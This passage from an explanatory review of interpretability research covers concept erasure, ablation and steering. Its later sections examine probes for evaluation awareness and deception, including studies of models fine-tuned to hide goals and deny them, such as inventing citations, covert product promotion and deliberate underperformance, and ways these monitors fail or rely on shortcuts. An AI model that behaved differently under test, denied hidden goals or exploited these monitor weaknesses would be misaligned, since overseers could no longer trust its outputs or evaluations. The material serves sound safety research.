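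Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. Erasing 256 of the 768 dimensions in an activation lowered their relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces of the same size. Most erasures in the pretrained models were incomplete, because a new probe could still beat chance when Jiang reached the limit of 256 dimensions, so a full erasure might have reduced accuracy further. The comparison was much less clear on the bracket task, where removing random directions alone lowered Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.418. These results from small models on artificial state-tracking tasks show that removing one direction can be misleading, but they do not test whether a model uses syntax or literary style.

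One parity network was an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet the network lost no accuracy. It had no later layer in which to work out the answer again, so the activations must still have held the answer in a form that the linear probes missed.

### What erasure guarantees

Ravfogel and colleagues had seen the same limit in word embeddings. After they erased the difference between words associated with men and with women, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still separated them with 85.0% accuracy.

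Nullspace projection also removes a great deal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds and disturbed the other words less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are enough. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. This holds for the usual kinds of training loss, including that of logistic regression. The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance:

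$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ selects the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. If the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction, the rescaling does nothing, and *MidSteer* (2026) shows that LEACE then amounts to projecting out a single concept direction. LEACE erased part-of-speech information from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label.

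Information can remain even when LEACE's guarantee holds. For example, an activation might be a single number that is 0 for every noun, −1 for two-thirds of verbs and 2 for the rest. Nouns and verbs both average 0, so LEACE would change nothing and logistic regression would learn nothing. But the rule "verb unless the number is 0" would never be wrong. Even sorting the words from lowest to highest would put a random verb before a random noun two-thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which measures ranking, when the averages are equal.

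A property erased across a whole collection can also remain detectable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a set of biographies where a classifier cannot predict gender overall but can still predict it among the nurses.

### Grammar in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to test whether BERT needs linguistic properties to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer and passed the result to BERT's unchanged output layer. In the version shown here, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before they erased anything.

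| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

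Probes could find the start and end of phrases well above chance, but erasing this information from BERT's last layer did not harm its word predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage caused by erasure. BERT may still use phrase boundaries before the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased the boundaries from earlier layers, erasure in the middle layers did the most harm.

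The first row is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, because erasing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties with both methods. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which again started at 94.1%.

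| Property | Nullspace projection | Equal number of random directions | LEACE | Equal number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases. With LEACE, removing random directions had little effect, while removing the grammatical ones did more damage. BERT's predictions therefore depend on directions that carry grammatical information, but losing the grammatical relation lowers performance by about 7 points rather than 87.

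Both teams also added the correct labels back and retrained the output layer. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy recovered to about 97% after LEACE and to 87–97% after nullspace projection. They treat this recovery as evidence that the missing property had caused the loss of accuracy. But a label such as "plural noun" does not specify which noun BERT should predict, so the activations must still have held most of the information about the word. Some of the original collapse probably occurred because the output layer could not use the altered activations.

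Elazar and colleagues then compared the loss of accuracy across kinds of words, this time with the word hidden from BERT. After they erased the broad part of speech, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for instance predicting "rotate" where the text had "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

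Erasing the category seems to have removed BERT's information about what kind of word the sentence needed. It also removed much of the information about the specific word, because most determiners are "the" or "a". Words that can be either nouns or verbs, like those in Houghton and colleagues' study, would allow a cleaner test, but that study measured only what probes could still detect, not the model's predictions.

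A later layer can also restore what an earlier one lost, since it can draw on the rest of the sentence. When the word was visible and Elazar and colleagues erased its broad part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The LEACE paper therefore erased part-of-speech information at every layer, in models with up to 30 billion parameters. It measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. For Pythia 12B it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting from token frequencies alone gives an error of 2.66 on the same text. Losing the parts of speech should not make a model worse than that, so some of the damage to Pythia must have come from the erasure disrupting the model in other ways.

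### Trees and ungrammatical sentences

Parts of speech label single words. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a representation of a whole tree, with a method adapted from the structural probe. The models read a description of a small tree of numbered nodes and had to write out the shortest path between some of them. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the researchers found five directions that reflected the distance between nodes and one that reflected depth, then removed all six while the model worked.

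Removing the tree directions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions along which the model's activations varied most during its reasoning, and slightly less than removing the six that varied most on the node numbers themselves. The tree directions clearly matter, but no more for accuracy than other prominent directions. The probes were restricted to the ten directions of greatest variation, so any directions they identified would be prominent. Removing six random directions from those ten would show whether losing the tree information caused the drop in accuracy.

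The researchers did use random directions in a second test, on mathematical word problems, where a language model had labelled the tree formed by the steps of each solution. Removing the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 points, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it by 2.75. For a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. The random directions came from the whole activation, where most directions carry little variation, so this is a weaker control. Results were mixed on a third task, finding the common ancestor of two nodes. The model kept 52% of its correct answers after the tree directions were removed and 73% after random directions were removed, but removing the tree directions also corrected some wrong answers. None of these trees was the parse tree of a sentence, so the study does not show that models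 use syntax.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for something simpler than a tree: internal detectors that respond to bad grammar. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. For the 13 kinds of error in BLiMP, they picked the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentence of each pair and set them to zero. If the features detect violations, three things should follow:

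- Ungrammatical sentences should become more likely.
- Grammatical sentences should hardly change.
- The effect on ungrammatical sentences should be the larger one.

They tested six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3.5 9B, and compared every result with the effect of removing random features. The first prediction held for between 6 and 13 kinds of error in each model. All three predictions held at once, with statistical significance, for one kind of error in GPT-2 and for none in the other models. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, so these features evidently affect how likely a sentence is in general.

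The third requirement was stricter than it sounds, because the formula tests whether ungrammatical sentences end up more likely than grammatical ones after the removal, not just whether they gained more. Removing the features for determiner-noun agreement raised ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and grammatical ones by 0.05, yet these features failed because the grammatical sentences were still more likely. The study therefore somewhat understates how selective the features are. But the second requirement does not have this problem, and it was not met in most cases either.

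The success of Wang, Qiu and colleagues' grammaticality probes is compatible with this result. A probe can combine many features that each serve other purposes too, so a property may be easy to decode even if the model has no dedicated detector for it.

### Neurons for literary style

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied ablation to literary style. It compared the activity of neurons in GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with their activity on an imitation by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 differed at the 5% significance level. If the neurons that distinguish the two texts most strongly also produce literary style, removing them should make the model's writing less literary. Removing one neuron from a late layer lowered a style score by 13.4%, but removing 50 raised it from 0.793 to 0.997.

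Enkhbayar concludes, plausibly, that a neuron can respond to a style without helping to produce it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

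The experiment on Melville is weak evidence for the conclusion. The style score combines only the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so a damaged model that rambles on in short words without ending its sentences could score very well. Enkhbayar tested only three prompts and reports no comparison with removing 50 random neurons. One prompt is the opening of *Bartleby*, which the unaltered model continues almost exactly as Melville did, so that part of the baseline looks like recitation. The paper also gives the maximum effect size as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. Showing that the removal improved the style would require at least human readers, new prompts and a random control.

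More than four-fifths of the neurons responded differently to the two texts, so it is doubtful that they respond to style specifically. The texts also differ in vocabulary and plot, and the comparison did not control for either.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An ablation can even break a model by removing a direction that doesn't normally contribute to its output. For example, a tiny network could turn an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$, then output twice the second number plus the third, leaving the first unused. Its output is always $x$, which comes entirely from the third number.

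Now suppose a probe reads $x$ from the direction $w = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which it can do perfectly because of the first number. Removing that direction gives

$$(x, 0, x) \;\to\; \left(\tfrac{x}{2},\, -\tfrac{x}{2},\, x\right)$$

and the output becomes $2 \times (-x/2) + x = 0$. The network seems to have lost $x$ completely, although the one number it relied on has not changed. The ablation pushed the second number, which is normally always zero, to a value that cancels the third.

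Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built this network to explain a problem with patching, which replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input. They also found the problem in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model has to end a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, for example, the model should name Mary as the person who receives it. To do this, the model tracks which name came first.

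The researchers searched one component of the model for a direction that carries this information. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But patching the whole component did not reduce it at all, which suggests that the component normally plays little part. They then removed the portion of the direction that the next set of weights ignores, like the first number in the tiny network. This should have made little difference if the model had been using the direction, but the effect fell to 13.5%. When they did the same to a direction in the main activation that passes from layer to layer, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

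### One direction, several effects

All these methods treat a direction as if it stood for one thing, so that more of the direction means more of the property. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against building on that assumption. Hewitt, who co-developed the structural probe, worked with steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A single vector $v$ steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength $\alpha$ at which Hewitt added it:

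$$h' = h + \alpha_i v, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

One task was to write negative responses. If $v$ represented negativity, increasing the steering strength $\alpha$ should have made the responses more negative, but other values of $\alpha$ produced unrelated behaviour. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward its own task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

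Hewitt found these vectors by optimising them for this purpose, so the experiments show that such directions exist but not that they are common. A direction from a probe trained on ordinary text may behave more simply, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Hewitt rejects the objection that the optimised vectors are unnatural, arguing that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that favours the alternatives and that optimised vectors steer better. These cases are enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who reads a direction as a concept. Even if a probe's direction predicts an author and adding it makes the prose sound more like that author, adding it at another strength may have a quite different effect.

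Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports a related mismatch in Gemma 2 2B. Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features and checked whether the intended concept's feature was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than by chance. The autoencoder may have missed some concepts or split them across several features, so the mismatch may not be due to the vectors.

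Removing a direction tests only one change in its strength, from the usual value to zero. Researchers could also halve, double or reverse it, and check tasks that should not depend on the property it is thought to represent. If some of these changes to a direction labeled "Melville's sentence structure" also affected the model's arithmetic, that label would be wrong or at least incomplete.

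## Can layout and sentence patterns be shortcuts too?

A familiar sentence pattern or a multiple-choice layout can mislead a model or probe just as a telltale word can. For example, two of the three rules of thumb that HANS tests for depend on how words are arranged. So even if a direction carries sentence structure, a model or probe that uses it may be relying on a shortcut.

### Sentence patterns and subjects

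In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn to link sentence patterns with topics. A pattern here is a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. The nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern, and a model they tested still answered "France".

They created such links deliberately by taking facts from a collection based on Wikipedia and giving each kind of fact its own pattern. A fact about a country, for example, might become "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples, then tested them on altered sentences. The table shows how often the models answered correctly. The first figure in each cell is for the pattern the model had learned for that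 kind of fact, and the second is for a pattern from another kind.

| Version of the sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms for key words | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms for key words | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

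Reversing the meaning with antonyms lowered the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points, while switching to another pattern lowered it by more than 40. But the pattern alone was not enough, because accuracy also collapsed when random words filled the same sequence of parts of speech. Swapping a few key words for antonyms leaves the rest of the sentence in place, so the models probably relied on a combination of the pattern and some of its words. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore a striking but atypical example.

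The design also made the pattern unusually useful to the models. Shaib and colleagues kept the sentences vague so that the wording would not reveal the subject. "Paris has a fundamental association with" could end in many ways, and the pattern was one of the few clues to which kind of answer fit the training data. The experiment shows that models can learn to depend on a pattern, but not that they would follow it over a clearly worded question.

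Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. When they replaced that wording with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of tweets correctly 85% of the time on familiar templates and 48% on unfamiliar ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 69% and 36%, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it trained on these templates. A model that fails on a template once will often fail again with synonyms, whatever the reason, so this method would produce some gap even if the model had linked no pattern to any subject.

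*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports a related weakness in mathematics. Models failed more often on word problems with complex sentences, and restructuring the sentences corrected some of the wrong answers. The paper attributes the failures to unfamiliar sentence patterns, but complex sentences may simply be harder to process.

### Does a probe detect a test or its layout?

The same problem affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers worry that a model that behaves better when it detects a test would make the results misleading. They often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, such as four options labelled A to D, and users' requests rarely do.

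Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the layout and the purpose of prompts separately. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of prompts:

- benchmark questions in their usual layout, from the collections MMLU, ARC and GSM8K
- everyday requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots
- ShareGPT requests that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems
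- the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations

Devbunova trained a standard probe on the first two sets, with 1,076 prompts in each, and a second probe on all four sets. The ShareGPT requests were originally much shorter than the benchmark questions, so Devbunova sampled them to match in length. The table shows the share of each set that the probes classified as tests, using activations from layer 24.

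| Prompts | Standard probe | Trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions, usual layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Everyday requests, usual layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday requests, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Benchmark dialogue, conversational layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe classified almost every reformatted request as a test and none of the MuTual lines as one. Results at the other layers were nearly identical. Rewriting the everyday requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was not just detecting formal language.

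While rewriting, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer, which introduced another cue. Devbunova found and removed it. With the answers present, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, compared with 94–95% without them, so the answers had partly hidden the effect of layout.

Devbunova's result shows that the probe depended on the benchmark format, but not whether it depended on the arrangement of the text or on the words that come with it. Multiple-choice questions contain option letters and often words like "which", and a bag-of-words classifier could count these.

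Whether the 94.5% were mistakes is also debatable. People seldom give an assistant four labelled options when they want help, so a model could reasonably conclude from such a prompt that it was being tested. Devbunova labelled the prompts by their source, which the model could not know. The experiment shows that the standard probe cannot separate a prompt's purpose from its layout, but Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

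### Did training on all four sets fix the problem?

Training on all four sets cut the error on reformatted requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. However, in both layouts, all the everyday requests came from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising ShareGPT material, which might differ from the benchmarks in subject or in the kind of help people ask for. In the benchmark layout, it could also have recognised DeepSeek-V3's phrasing.

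The MuTual lines make this more likely. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test without the question that accompanies it in MuTual. Devbunova calls this set an approximation. The second probe classified 100% of these lines as tests, probably because it had learned what MuTual dialogue looks like.

Devbunova tested the second probe on a random fifth of the same data, so a probe that recognised the prompts' sources would have done just as well. The only new sources were AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety testing. Both probes classified all 920 of these prompts as ordinary use. This is a failure if the probes should detect any prompt written for a test, but a bare harmful request may contain nothing that would lead the model to treat it as one.

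A better check would use several benchmarks and several collections of real conversations, and present prompts from each in both layouts. Researchers could then withhold whole collections from the probe's training. If the probe still worked on them, recognising familiar sources could not explain its success.

### Choosing the words that announce a test

Another approach is to write matching prompts by hand. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs, each presenting the same task once as a request for help and once as a test. The prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, which removes the usual layout cue. But their wording still differs, since one may mention a benchmark or a test, and the researchers have to choose that wording.

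In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a probe's direction depends on the prompt's wording. Noël wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. For each pair, the probe's direction was the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt. Noël compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.9995 when the tasks changed but the wording stayed the same, and it averaged 0.37 when the wording changed.

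Changing the wording could even reverse the relationship between a model's size and its score. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between size and score. Another pair, which announced the test in the same words but described ordinary use differently, gave −0.82. In total, 21 pairs gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises with size, and both results fall within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

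Noël used a standard formula for the reliability of a measurement to work out what would help:

$$R = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{W}{k} + \dfrac{T}{n} + \dfrac{E}{kn}}$$

Here $R$ is the reliability and $M$ is how much the models really differ on average. $W$ and $T$ measure how much the differences between models depend on the wording and on the test items, and $E$ is the remaining variation. There are $k$ wordings and $n$ groups of items. With one wording and one group of items, the reliability was 0.018 out of 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores, though this figure comes from four closely related models and a deliberately varied set of prompts.

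The data used to score these probes also contained a shortcut. The 400 prompts came from a collection in which the tests were multiple-choice questions and the rest were real requests. A bag-of-words classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" for the tests and "write" for the requests. A probe that detected only the multiple-choice layout, or the words that go with it, would have scored very well.

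### Lying, joking and acting

Researchers disagree more sharply about probes for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train such a probe. The model reads the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", twice, once after a system prompt (a standing instruction) to pretend to be honest and once after a system prompt to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the model's activations on the statement, excluding its last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

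The words of the statement cannot help the probe because they are identical. But the instruction predicts the label perfectly, and so does anything else it changes in the activations, such as a representation of role-playing.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes on harmless tasks. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both on Llama 3.3 70B, one with paired instructions and the other with scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Both probes wrongly flagged 87–100% of responses as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, played a game of giving wrong answers, or recited an actor's lines. The rates stayed below 36% when it paraphrased or translated a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien visiting Earth.

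The results do not all point to one shortcut. Sarcasm and wrong answers are false statements, so a probe that detected falsehood would flag them. The alien was sometimes right, naming Russia as the largest country in one published example, which may partly explain the lower rate there. But the reciting actor and the translator both worked with lines from the same deceptive scenes, so falsehood alone cannot explain the difference between them. The actor speaks as the character, while the translator only passes on the character's words. The translations and paraphrases also included explanatory remarks, which may have lowered their scores, since Gupta and colleagues averaged over the whole response.

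The clearest evidence against the probes comes from a test in which the model gave answers suited to a fourteenth-century farmer. The probe trained on scenes raised false alarms 96% of the time and the one trained on instructions only 4%, so they cannot both be detecting the same thing. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results apply to these two probes and may not hold for others.

The right answer also depends on what the probe is for. Gupta and colleagues treat a model as honest when it states a peasant's false beliefs in character, because the statements aren't meant to deceive. They would be lies under the definition in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which for safety reasons covers anything that contradicts the model's answers in its usual role as an assistant. A user who believes a chatbot playing a conspiracy theorist is misinformed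 under either definition. The same detection could therefore count as a false alarm in one study and as correct in the other.

Von Klinski and colleagues collected true and false answers from models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false ones followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. They then put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt.

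They also built a test in which formatting conflicts with truth. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One answer, "(13)", is correct but in the wrong brackets, and the other is "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Formatting conflicts with truth |
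|---|---|---|---|
| Paired instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenes with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When the wrong answer had the correct brackets, the probe trained on paired instructions ranked it above the right answer in 83% of comparisons. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test, and the other one gave reversed scores on several tests. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes with honesty in the training data.

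They also trained their own probe on questions where the system prompt requires a wrong answer, so that telling the truth means disobeying. Its perfect score on the brackets is good evidence that this broke the link, because the training data contained a different kind of disobedience. Other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied scored almost perfectly on all three of the team's shortcut tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

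### Kinds of intent or kinds of wording?

Natarajan and colleagues have a more favourable explanation for why deception probes depend so much on their prompts. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

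They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement, and that probes trained with different prompts detect different kinds of intent. For example, a probe trained with a prompt about concealment should be better at detecting when a model is hiding something.

The 70.6% figure cannot establish this, because prompts about concealment and white lies differ in wording as well as in the intent they describe. Noël's experiment concerned evaluation awareness, but it shows that a direction can change greatly when only the wording changes. The share of variation also depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The statements were all simple facts, so it isn't surprising that they accounted for less of the variation.

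More direct evidence comes from 16 sets of responses that Natarajan and colleagues generated, one for each kind of deception. The probe designed for a given kind was among the best three in 8 of the 16 sets, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the general-purpose probe in 12. Matching the prompt to the kind of deception therefore seems to help somewhat. But the probes for six kinds, including forgery, evasion and white lies, gave very similar scores. Those six prompts differ in both wording and intent, so neither seems to matter as much as the 70.6% might suggest.

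Using several prompts for each kind of deception would help settle the question. If probes for concealment agreed with one another regardless of how their prompts were worded, but disagreed with probes for white lies, intent would be the better explanation.

### Lies that the text cannot reveal

The best evidence for deception probes comes from falsehoods that no reader could detect. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned or obtained eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. One, for example, invents citations when asked about AI safety. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The same denial can then be a lie from one model and true from another, so a reader can't tell which it is from its words or structure.

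They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 families of data, with equal numbers of truthful and false examples and controls for length. In nearly all of these, the conversation itself or common knowledge was enough to identify the falsehood, so the hidden goals were a demanding test of whether the probes had learned something more general. On five of the eight models, their most flexible probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. On the other three, it scored 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63.

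This rules out the simplest text shortcuts when two different models give the same denial. Within one model, though, the lies and the honest denials concern different goals. The model had also been trained to deny its own goal, so the probe might detect a familiar topic or a rehearsed answer.

One of the eight models provides a partial check. It promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers while flagging 2% of honest ones. The model does not promote Bird Labs to users of the free version, and when it denied the goal to them, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. If the probe had detected only that the model knew about Bird Labs, it should have flagged many more. However, the training was specific to business customers, so the probe may still have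 detected a rehearsed answer.

Reading the activations also gave no clear advantage over asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Both results suggest that the models contain usable information about their own falsehoods, but a probe is not always needed to get it.

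The lowest score, 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has that goal, so its denial would not be a lie. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026) also reports evidence that models trained to lie may lack the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. The explanation is plausible, but researchers need a separate test of belief, because otherwise they could excuse any failure of a probe in the same way.

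A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful detector either. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 18.9% of them when the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns. Setting the threshold to flag 2% raised detection to 56.8%.

### Separating the cue from the label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show why more data of the same kind cannot remove a shortcut. The system prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the other number to a rival. If researchers train a probe to read the secret number using only conversations with allies, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so nothing in the data determines which of them the probe should learn.

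In conversations with rivals, the true number and the expected answer are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the true number must have an AUROC of $1-a$ for the expected answer. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time, a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true number. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which by itself would have suggested that the model had lost or hidden the truth.

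The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the number, so the probe may only have read a retained copy of it. But the experiment shows that a very low score is not enough to conclude that the information is gone.

Devbunova's standard probe had the same problem, because every test in its training data had a benchmark layout and no everyday request did. Adding the other two sets separated purpose from layout, but purpose was still tied to the source. Researchers need to vary each cue they suspect independently of the label, as Liu and colleagues did with content by using the same passages from two Bible translations.

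Researchers can do this only for cues they have thought of, so tests on unseen sources also matter. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenes and tested them on three other data sets, about insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Restricting a probe to 8 to 15 selected components of the activations made it almost as good as one trained on the new data. The role-playing scenes had therefore contained nearly all the information the probe needed. But the researchers selected the components using labelled examples from the new data, and a developer monitoring for a kind of deception nobody has caught yet would have no such examples.
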